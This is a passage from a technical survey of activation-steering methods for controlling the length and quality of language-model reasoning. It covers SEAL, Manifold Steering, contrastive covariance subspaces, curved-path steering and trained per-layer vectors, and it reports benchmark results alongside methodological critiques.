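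The confidence direction also controlled length over longer stretches. Adding it continuously from an earlier proposal onwards shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, while subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511, with little change in accuracy. Weak steering from the first token cut length by 8 to 20 percent, but Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. Waiting until after the first 5,000 tokens to steer recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that some early backtracking is useful, but it also gave up about half or more of the reduction in length.

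### Length before the first step

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of a model's reasoning is set before it starts writing. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the token that opens the chain of thought to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. On mathematics problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. However, the probe might be detecting problem difficulty rather than a planned length, since harder problems take longer.

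They built their steering vector from problem difficulty too. The problems come in five levels, so they subtracted the average activation for level 1 from the average for each of the other levels, then averaged the four resulting vectors. The four had cosine similarities of around 0.99. Subtracting the same average from all four would by itself give a similarity of only about 0.5. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens, so harder problems move activations further in nearly the same direction.

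Sheng and colleagues then added this vector at every layer and every token. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Strength −0.2 | Unsteered | Strength +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 959 tokens, 8.0% | 7,428 tokens, 13.9% | 7,785 tokens, 19.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% | 6,998 tokens, 33.9% | 8,380 tokens, 40.3% |
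| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 tokens, 17.4% | 5,881 tokens, 55.8% | 7,274 tokens, 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |

Steering can easily shorten reasoning, but on questions this hard it lowers accuracy. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The distilled models score below that at −0.2, which suggests that strong steering does harm beyond shortening the reasoning. On easy mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, milder negative steering saved many tokens without lowering accuracy. Steering is less reliable at lengthening reasoning, and in the 14-billion-parameter model, steering in either direction shortened it. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* argues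 that one uniform shift is too restrictive. Its method, FlowSteer, replaces the single vector with a learned shift that depends on the input.

So the direction is present before generation, and steering along it changes the length of the reasoning. It is less clear whether its value before generation sets that length, because the steering continued throughout the response. A cleaner test of planning would change the activation only at the opening token.

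Steering works partly by changing the score of the token that closes the chain of thought. Negative steering raised that score, and positive steering lowered it. To test whether this explained the whole effect, Sheng and colleagues multiplied the score directly by 0.8 or by 2. Multiplying by 0.8 reduced accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark to almost zero in all five models. Multiplying by 2 barely changed most models, but the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning fell from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, its final answers ran to 5,795 tokens, and its accuracy dropped from 92 to 56 percent. They take this as evidence that the change in score is a result of planning, not the mechanism behind it. But multiplying the score is a crude intervention, and adding a constant as large as the change that steering produces would be a fairer comparison.

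### Damping reflection with SEAL

Instead of targeting overall length, one can target the steps that use it up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, noticed that incorrect solutions contained more rechecking and more changes of approach than correct ones of similar difficulty. This doesn't show that those steps cause errors, since a model that is stuck has more reason to recheck. Their method tests the idea by suppressing the steps:

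1. Collect solutions to 1,000 training problems and split them into steps at blank lines.
2. Label a step as reflection if it begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check", as transition if it begins with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach", and as execution otherwise.
3. Take the activation at each blank line and compute v = (mean for execution) − (mean for reflection and transition).
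4. While the model solves new problems, add v at the blank lines between steps.

SEAL steers models toward execution and away from reflection and transition, which are both kinds of backtracking. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from 67.0 to 78.0 percent and cut the average response from 4,526 tokens to 3,154. The accuracy gains were smaller in larger models, at 3.6 points for 7 billion parameters and 0.6 for 32 billion. Steering the 7-billion model away from execution lowered its accuracy from 85.8 to 65.0 percent, so the direction of steering matters. Removing as much reflection as possible did not always give the best results.

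Those results use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. This makes reasoning models prone to endless repetition, and DeepSeek recommends sampling to prevent it. When Chen and colleagues sampled, the unsteered 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 79.9 percent, higher than the steered model under greedy decoding, and SEAL added only 1.7 points. Much of the original 11-point gain probably came from avoiding repetition. More of the gain remained on programming problems, where SEAL with sampling added 6.6 points in both a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model, using a vector computed from mathematics problems.

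A simpler method, lowering the scores of words like "wait" and "alternatively", raised the small model's greedy accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.6 percent, close to SEAL's 78.0. The methods differed more in their effect on reflection. With those words penalised, the model wrote more reflection steps phrased differently, whereas SEAL reduced these as well. SEAL has since become a standard baseline, including for Manifold Steering.

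### Extraction points that do not reproduce

SEAL relies on keywords to find reflection. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how dependable the points found by keywords are. They took 541 places where keywords had detected reflection or transition in the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had the model write ten new continuations from the text before each place and counted how many showed the behaviour again.

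On average, the behaviour recurred in 16.7 percent of runs. At 292 places, none of the ten runs reproduced it. Only 36 places reproduced it in at least eight of ten runs, and the other 93.3 percent of places count as unstable.

Rechecking that appears in only some runs can still be genuine, since a model with a 30 percent chance of rechecking will sometimes do it. But SEAL uses the activation at the blank line, before the model has chosen its next word. That activation depends only on the preceding text, so it is the same in all ten runs. It can encode how likely the model is to recheck, but not whether it will in a particular run. Where that likelihood is low, there may be little for a steering vector to capture.

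The remedy combines stability filtering, which keeps only the 36 reliable places, with content-subspace projection, which tries to remove the parts of the steering vector that reflect the problems' subject matter. Zhuang and colleagues run the model on the questions alone, average the activations for each question, and find the four directions along which these averages vary most. They then remove the steering vector's components along those directions. This assumes that the behaviour depends little on these directions. If that is wrong, the projection weakens the vector.

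In a test with responses limited to 1,024 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% |
| SEAL | 42.6% |
| Projection only | 44.2% |
| Filtering only | 49.6% |
| Both | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from filtering. Adding projection raises accuracy by another 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the full method reached 78.4 percent, against 73.4 for SEAL and 60.8 without steering. Prompting the model to reflect less gave 67.2 percent. The same vector also beat SEAL by 5 and 6 points in two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, both of which began as copies of the model the vector came from.

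Zhuang and colleagues argue that filtering helps because unstable places add noise but little signal. One of their controls doesn't fit this explanation well. Vectors built from equally few places, chosen at random, scored 42.5 percent on average, the same as SEAL with all 541 places. If noise were the main problem, discarding 93 percent of the data at random should have lowered the score a lot. The stable places may instead be of a different kind, such as situations in which the model almost always rechecks. Continuations are also classified by keyword, so a stable place is strictly one where the model reliably writes the keywords.

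The accuracy figures depend heavily on how much room the model gets. All the results below are for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500.

| Study | Setting | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Greedy, 1,024 tokens | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Greedy, 4,096 tokens | 60.8% | 78.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Greedy | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Sampling | 79.9% | 81.6% |
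| Sheng and colleagues | Sampling, 16,384 tokens | 82.8% | 83.0% |

The last row steers towards longer reasoning and the others towards less reflection. With sampling and a generous length limit, the unsteered model beats every steered result obtained under greedy decoding. Under a tight limit, a vector that makes the model finish sooner will raise accuracy even if the reasoning is no better, because an unfinished solution scores zero. This is useful to anyone who has to work within such a limit. Showing that filtered vectors improve the reasoning itself would require repeating the comparison with SEAL under sampling and a limit that the unsteered model rarely reaches.

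## Does confining a steering vector to a subspace make it cleaner?

Projecting a steering vector onto a subspace can make it cleaner, but how much depends on what is contaminating the vector. A difference in means computed from a hundred examples contains random error, and projection removes the part of that error that lies outside the subspace. Collecting more examples also reduces random error. If the example sets differ systematically in some irrelevant way, such as topic, more examples don't help, and a principal subspace may well preserve the difference. Even a clean vector can do damage, because adding enough of it pushes activations to values that the model never produces on its own.

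### How Manifold Steering builds its vector

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, looked for a direction that represents overthinking, by which they mean redundant checking and deliberation. They sampled 20,000 mathematics questions and had distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answer each one five times. For each model, they built two sets of 500 questions:

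- In the redundant set, all five responses ran to the limit of about 16,000 tokens without finishing, and contained more than 20 hesitation words such as "wait" or "alternatively".
- In the concise set, all five responses took fewer than 1,000 tokens and contained no hesitation words.

For a redundant question, the researchers run the model on the question and its partial response up to a "wait", and record the activation at that word. For a concise question, they run the model on only the prompt and record the activation at the last token before the reasoning begins. They then take 100 examples from each set, discard outliers, compute the difference in means r (redundant minus concise), and rescale it to length 1.

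The two sets differ in much more than overthinking. One activation comes from deep inside a long solution and the other from before the solution starts. Questions that a model gets wrong in all five attempts are also presumably harder. In the 7B model, the sets overlap in early layers and separate in the middle and late ones. This suggests the vector encodes more than the word "wait", but differences in position or difficulty could also take several layers to emerge.

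To steer, Huang and colleagues change every activation, at every layer and token, to

h − α(r·h)r

At α = 1, this removes the component along r. Smaller values shrink the component, and larger ones reverse it. The effect compounds across layers. At α = 0.3, each layer leaves 70 percent of the component, so less than 3 percent remains after ten layers unless the model adds it back.

With this raw vector, the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH-500 problems became shorter as α increased. Then the reduction stalled, and above α = 1.5 the solutions grew longer again, until they were nearly as long as without steering. One steered response, to a question about powers of 4, was a 1 followed by a long run of zeros. Huang and colleagues blame interference noise, a part of r unrelated to overthinking.

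Their remedy is to run PCA on the activations and keep the ten largest components, which hold over 70 percent of the variance. With these components as the columns of a matrix U, the new vector is

r′ = UUᵀr / ‖UUᵀr‖

and r′ replaces r in the steering formula. They call the subspace a manifold, a word that usually allows for curvature, but it is flat.

With the projected vector, solutions kept getting shorter as α increased. Noise may explain the difference, but at least part of the rebound has a simpler explanation. Above α = 1, the formula reverses the component, and above 2, the reversed component grows from layer to layer, which could break a model even if r were exactly right. The string of zeros suggests that some of the extra length was broken text rather than renewed overthinking.

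The two vectors are also hard to compare at equal α. Both have length 1, but r′ lies entirely inside the subspace. If half the squared length of r survives projection, the same α moves a typical activation about twice as far along the kept direction with r′ as with r. Comparing accuracy at equal solution length would be fairer.

### How much noise does projection remove?

The theoretical case for projection rests on sampling error. An average over N examples misses the true mean by an error whose variance, in each direction, is the variance of the examples divided by N. A difference in means contains the errors of two averages, so the expected squared length of the error outside the subspace is

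(total variance outside the subspace) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two sets.

The 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 dimensions. Suppose a projection keeps 10 of them and the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. With 100 examples per set, the raw vector's expected squared error outside the subspace is 3,574 × 0.02, or about 71. The effect of this error depends on the size of the true difference. If the true difference has length 10 and lies inside the subspace, the raw vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with it, and the projected vector about 0.999. With 10,000 examples per set, the squared error falls to about 0.7, and the raw vector reaches 0.996 without projection.

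Assuming equal variance in every direction makes projection look better than it is, because it puts nearly all of the error outside the subspace. In real activations, the error is largest in the directions that vary most, which are the directions PCA keeps. If ten components account for 70 percent of the variance, they also account for 70 percent of the expected squared error, so projection removes only the other 30 percent. Increasing each set from 100 to 143 examples would reduce the error by the same amount.

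Projection may remove more than 30 percent of the error. The paper describes running PCA on both sets together, so the variance includes the gap between the sets, which isn't sampling error. If the gap accounted for 50 of the 70 percentage points inside the subspace, projection would remove 60 percent of the error. In the first version of their proof, Huang and colleagues inferred that the error was large partly from the number of dimensions outside the subspace, a step they later cut. Only the total variance outside the subspace matters, regardless of the number of dimensions.

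Huang and colleagues used all 500 examples per set to find the subspace but only 100 to compute the vector. Using all 500 for the vector would have cut its expected squared error by 80 percent, both inside and outside the subspace. Projection may partly achieve this indirectly. If the two sets are far apart, the first principal component roughly follows the line between their 500-example averages, so projecting the 100-example vector onto it comes close to recomputing the vector from 500 examples. An unprojected vector computed from all 500 would be the natural control.

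The theorem also depends on the true difference lying entirely inside the subspace. Without that assumption, the expected squared length of what projection discards has a second term:

(variance outside) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂) + (squared length of the true difference outside)

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose the true difference is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first coordinate. Projection gives a vector along (1, 0), whose cosine similarity with the true difference is 0.6 however many examples are used, while the raw vector converges to the true difference. PCA doesn't guarantee that the second term is small, and some vectors trained to improve reasoning have little component along high-variance directions.

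The paper's account of the intervention also omits two terms, and including them strengthens the case for projection. Let r = a + b, where a is the wanted part and b the unwanted part. The main text splits the change to an activation into (a·h)a and (b·h)b, but multiplying out (r·h)r gives (a·h)b and (b·h)a as well.

For example, let a = (0.8, 0), b = (0, 0.6) and h = (5, 1). At α = 1, steering subtracts (3.68, 2.76), but the two terms in the main text add up to only (3.2, 0.36). Most of the unwanted change comes from (a·h)b, which is large because the activation has a large component along the wanted direction. The proof in the appendix includes all four terms.

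A second theorem concerns how the unwanted change grows from layer to layer. Its proof assumes that the growth factor is above 1 without deriving or measuring it, and the same assumption would make the wanted change grow too.

### Shorter solutions at similar accuracy

Whatever the reason, the projected vector shortens reasoning considerably. The table shows four of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark that Huang and colleagues tested.

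| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | SEAL | Manifold Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 2,035 tokens, 76.7% | 1,076 tokens, 76.9% | 593 tokens, 77.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 3,824 tokens, 88.2% | 2,651 tokens, 87.8% | 2,239 tokens, 88.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 11,278 tokens, 33.3% | 9,789 tokens, 46.7% | 9,457 tokens, 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 9,986 tokens, 66.7% | 8,563 tokens, 60.0% | 8,132 tokens, 63.3% |

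The reductions in length are large, especially on the easier problems of GSM8K. The changes in accuracy are mostly too small to interpret. The 0.2-point gain on MATH-500 is one problem, and the 14-billion-parameter model's 3.3-point loss on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30.

The 8-billion-parameter model gains five problems on AIME, but it also gains four with SEAL and four with Dynasor, which stops the model early once its answer has settled. Because three such different methods help by about the same amount, the most likely causes are an unlucky unsteered run or solutions that hit the 16,384-token limit.

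The vector came from mathematics problems, but it also shortened responses to programming problems and difficult science questions by 12 to 27 percent, with accuracy roughly unchanged.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of projection, because the results table omits the raw vector. The baselines were also tuned less. Huang and colleagues chose a layer and strength for each of their models by testing on MATH-500 itself, while SEAL ran at its published settings. The choice of layer mattered a great deal in the 7-billion-parameter model, where a vector from layer 27 gave the result in the table, but one from layer 25 cut solutions to 1,070 tokens and accuracy to 72.2 percent.

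In all four models the best vector came from the last layer, just before the model chooses the next word. Part of the effect may therefore come from making particular words less likely. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking, would help test this.

Stronger steering shortens solutions further but lowers accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, setting α to 0.5 cut solution length on MATH-500 by 77.1 percent, but accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues settled on 0.3. Removing noise from the vector doesn't remove the trade-off, because a model that stops checking its work will miss some errors.

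### Keeping what is specific to the target

More data averages out random error but does not remove a confound, an irrelevant difference present throughout the examples. PCA may even select for a confound such as topic, because topic can produce large variance.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, choose the subspace differently. They collect examples of a target concept and of several other concepts, and measure every activation from a common centre, the average of all the class means. For each class they compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far, in mean square, its activations lie from that centre in each direction. They then form

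A = S(target) − w × (average S of the other classes)

and keep the k directions along which A is largest. The weight w sets how heavily the method penalises directions that other classes share. The steering vector is the target's average displacement from the centre, projected onto those directions.

A case with two directions shows how this differs from PCA:

| Direction | Scatter of target | Average scatter of other classes | Difference at w = 1 |
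|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Target concept | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With only one direction, PCA on the target's activations would keep topic if the scatter came from variation within the class, whereas the contrastive method would keep the target concept.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by adding a confound to the training examples. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which the model must work a given concept, such as fishing, into its answers to unrelated requests. In one version of the training examples, about 90 percent came from a single topic. The unprojected vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The contrastive vector had a similarity of 0.071 and scored 0.543. Removing the topic direction by hand, using topic labels that the contrastive method doesn't require, gave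 a score of 0.583.

They also compared methods without a planted confound, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
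| Principal components of target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive subspace | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

The principal-component baseline selects directions by variance, as Manifold Steering does, but it is a different method. In Gemma, it beat the plain difference in means on two benchmarks and lost on the other two. In the Llama and Qwen models, it beat the difference in means on personality and emotion. The contrastive subspace beat every other steering method in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but asking for the concept in the prompt still worked best on AxBench.

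Some of the gain comes from measuring displacement from the common centre. Projection alone added 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench when applied to an ordinary difference in means. For some concepts the tuning procedure set w to 0, which switches off the penalty on other classes, so the gain doesn't always come from the contrast between classes.

None of these tests involved long reasoning. Responses were at most 300 tokens long, and Xenos and colleagues turned off Qwen3's long chain of thought. The method should carry over to long reasoning where researchers have labelled several kinds of reasoning step, as Venhoff and colleagues did, since the other behaviours could serve as the competing classes. But the penalty could then remove something useful, because the vectors for backtracking and expressing uncertainty overlap, and the shared part may help cause backtracking. On AxBench, performance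 peaked with about 20 competing concepts and declined with 50. Xenos and colleagues attributed the decline to noise and correlated concepts.

The method also could not fix the example sets behind Manifold Steering, where every redundant example comes from mid-solution and every concise one from before the solution starts. With only these two classes, position in the text and overthinking both mark the redundant set equally well, so no calculation on the activations can tell them apart. Separating them requires better examples, such as concise solutions cut at a comparable point.

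### Leaving the region of normal activations

On ordinary text, a model's activations occupy only part of the activation space, and training has shaped the later layers to handle that part. Steering can move an activation outside it, where there is no particular reason to expect sensible output from the later layers. Many researchers use this to explain why strong steering produces repetition and garbled text.

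Projecting a steering vector onto a subspace does little to keep activations within the range the model normally produces. Suppose activations along the first principal component have a standard deviation of 1. Adding 10 units of that component keeps the activation inside the principal subspace but moves it far outside that range.

A large vector also weakens the other information in an activation, however clean the vector is. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If the added vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the sum is √2 times as long, and rescaling shrinks the original activation to about 71 percent of its former size.

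Removing a component avoids some of these problems, but it also has no proper target. Suppose activations along the overthinking direction average 8 in redundant reasoning and 5 in concise reasoning. Subtracting 3 would bring the redundant average to the concise one, but removing the component sets it to 0, well below the concise average. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) similarly argues that pushing away from overthinking without a defined target risks causing underthinking. According to the paper, efficient reasoning steps form a concentrated region, which could serve as the target. FlowSteer, the method in *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, also has a target, because it learns to transform the distribution of verbose activations into that of concise ones.

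### Following the curve

When normal activations lie on a curve, even moderate steering can push them off it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. When they averaged the activations for each correct answer, the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the days of the week. Their method, which they also call manifold steering, is a form of curved-path steering and has little in common with Huang and colleagues' method of the same name.

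If we treat the loop as a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where normal activations never lie. The midpoint of the arc is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday. The whole straight line lies in the plane of the circle, so projecting it onto that plane would not change it.

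Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer, they replaced the model's layer-28 activation with a point on a path between two averages, and read off the probabilities it gave to each answer. They compared two paths, where t runs from 0 to 1:

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the two averages, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation.

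On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas on the straight path probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words near the midpoint became more likely than any single answer.

To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's unsteered output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs deviated from it. The table gives these totals. It also shows how well distances between activations, measured along the first curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve.

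| Concept | Correlation, curved | Correlation, straight | Straying, curved | Straying, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's answers, although they searched only within 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model that predicts numbers from a distribution. Straight-line steering moved its predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer.

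Both paths end at the same activation, so the curve has no advantage if the only goal is to make the model answer "Thursday". It helps at the points in between, which correspond to intermediate steering strengths. These matter for reasoning, where the aim is usually to reduce rechecking somewhat without eliminating it.

### From weekdays to open-ended reasoning

The weekday experiments involve some arithmetic, but the model answers with a single token, and the researchers know the order of the possible answers in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues list both as limitations and add that they steered only the final output, not the intermediate quantities in a computation. A chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens, each affecting the next, and there is no agreed order for the states a model passes through while solving a problem.

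Length is one property of reasoning that has a natural order, but the evidence suggests that fitting a curve to it would add little. The vectors that Sheng and colleagues computed for different difficulty levels pointed in almost the same direction, so the average activations for those levels lie close to a straight line. Choosing between proof strategies, or deciding when to abandon an approach, might involve more curvature, but a researcher would need a way to order such states before fitting a curve through them.

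*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) tests a geometry-based method on harder tasks. On four reasoning and code benchmarks, the method outperformed the unsteered model and three baselines in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Gemma 4 model, with a gain of about 4 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Two of the baselines, which apply fixed interventions, generally raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. This would be expected if fixed steering pushes activations out of their normal region, but perplexity can also rise when a model takes an unusual but good approach. A more direct test would measure how far steered activations lie from unsteered ones at comparable points in a solution, and whether that distance predicts wrong answers.

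## Can a few directions make a model reason better?

A few directions can make a model reason better, at least on problems with checkable answers and in open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Amplifying a subspace computed from example proofs raises accuracy on logic problems by about four points on average, although three worked examples in the prompt usually help more. Training the steering vectors produces larger gains. On mathematics, one trained vector per layer can match reinforcement learning on the whole model, though part of that gain has little to do with reasoning. The trained vectors lie almost entirely outside the high-variance directions that methods such as Manifold Steering keep, and nobody has yet explained why both approaches work.

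### Finding directions that two kinds of proof share

Fang and colleagues looked for directions that track the logic of an argument regardless of its notation. They used logic problems with two matching proofs, one in English and one in formulas such as bird(tweety). For each layer, their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both proofs of each problem and average the activations over the proof's tokens. This gives one English point and one symbolic point per problem.
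2. Run PCA on the English points and the symbolic points separately, keeping 98 percent of the variance in each.
3. Use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find one direction among the English points and one among the symbolic points, chosen so that positions along them correlate as strongly as possible across problems. Repeat until there are 32 such pairs.
4. Convert the 32 English-side directions back to the full residual stream and set them at right angles to one another.

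PCA also guards against chance correlations. The researchers had between 951 and 1,500 problems per benchmark, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so CCA on the raw activations could find perfect correlations in noise.

To steer, they amplify each generated token's projection onto this subspace at one layer, with the formula given earlier:

h + λ‖h‖ · Ph/‖Ph‖

Take h = (2, 1, 2) again, with the first two coordinates as the subspace. The length of h is 3, and its projection (2, 1, 0) has length 2.24. At λ = 0.1 the push has length 0.3, and the new activation is about (2.27, 1.13, 2). This makes the projection 13 percent longer.

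### Gains on logic problems

Fang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The table gives each model's average accuracy across the four benchmarks. "Majority of three" means sampling three solutions and taking the most common answer.

| Model | Plain chain of thought | Logical subspace | Three worked examples | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
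| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 58.2% | 64.0% | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 61.9% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.0% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.3% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 49.3% |

Steering raised accuracy over plain chain of thought in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 11 points. Some of these gains amount to only a handful of problems, but luck is unlikely to explain improvement in all 20. Three worked examples in the prompt beat steering in 11 of the 20 combinations and tied in one, but they were less reliable and lowered accuracy in three.

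Steering also required tuning. For each combination, Fang and colleagues tried up to eight layers and seven strengths on separate development problems and kept the best setting. The tuning doesn't directly inflate the test scores, but the plain prompt received none. Anyone with enough labelled problems to tune the steering could also write three worked examples for the prompt.

Combining steering with another method does not always beat steering alone. On PrOntoQA, a benchmark of puzzles about fictional creatures, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4 percent with steering, 72.4 percent with worked examples, and 74.6 percent with both. Adding steering to the majority vote raised accuracy from 79.0 to 81.0 percent.

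Part of the gain probably comes from keeping the model from repeating itself, as it did with SEAL. The main tests used greedy decoding with a limit of 1,024 tokens and counted a solution without an answer as wrong. In one example, the unsteered model kept repeating that it could conclude nothing, while the steered model drew the conclusion and stopped. On PrOntoQA, steering shortened previously wrong solutions by an average of about ten steps and lengthened previously right ones by about two.

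### Is the subspace about logic?

The random-subspace control shows that the choice of directions matters. On PrOntoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, steering along random directions gave no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy. Steering along the logical subspace with a negative λ lowered accuracy sharply.

Using more than the standard 32 directions did not help. A 32-dimensional subspace scored 75.4 percent, compared with 73.0 for 16 dimensions, 71.0 for 64 and 70.6 without steering. Fang and colleagues had tuned the layer and strength for 32 dimensions, which favours that choice.

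The control doesn't show that the subspace represents logic. Two proofs of the same problem also share names, properties and a verdict, and CCA would pick up any of these. The overlap is greatest for FOLIO, a benchmark without reference proofs, where both versions of a problem end with the same English sentence stating the correct label. Names and concept words had the largest share of their activation inside the subspace, ahead of words like "not" and "every".

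Transfer to other tasks is better evidence that the subspace contains something general. A subspace computed from PrOntoQA's proofs about fictional creatures raised accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, a set of exam-style reasoning questions, by 2.6 to 4.4 points in two models. It added 3.2 points on ReClor, another reading-based logic test, and left accuracy on a commonsense benchmark almost unchanged. The names in the original proofs can't explain these gains, but either better logic or a general tendency to commit to a conclusion could.

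Two more controls would help. Steering with the 32 largest principal components of the English proofs would show whether the symbolic proofs add anything. Adding one fixed vector would test whether the steering needs to depend on the activation. The formula amplifies the raw projection, including any part shared by all tokens. If that shared part is large, the method is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector.

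### Reusing vectors for new tasks

A new task may not need new directions at all. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, combine vectors that already represent general concepts. For reasoning tasks they use the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, and steer with

h + α₁v₁ + … + α₅v₅

Only the five coefficients change from task to task. An optimiser chooses them using 12 examples, about half of which the model originally got wrong. It favours combinations that make correct answers more likely on those, and heavily penalises any that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

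Performance improved by an average of 8.2 percent across nine reasoning and safety tasks and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the five reasoning tasks, the average gain was about 2.9 percentage points. The largest was on programming in Llama 3.1 8B, where the score rose from 59.1 to 72.3 percent. The combination used for programming increased conscientiousness and reduced openness, which fits a task with little room for exploration. It is less clear why combining personality traits should improve reasoning in general.

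The choice of vectors to combine matters. When Han and colleagues used vectors for safety concepts on the reasoning tasks, accuracy fell on every task. The optimiser could have left the model unchanged by setting every coefficient to zero, so the drop also shows that a combination tuned on 12 examples can suit those examples and still lower accuracy on the rest.

### Training one vector per layer

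Training can find directions that nobody thought to look for. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream after that layer at every token.

They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 solutions out of 16 are correct, those four have an advantage of +0.75 and the other twelve have −0.25. Training adjusts the vectors to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

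The table compares this with reinforcement learning on all the weights, using average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Trained vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
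| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |

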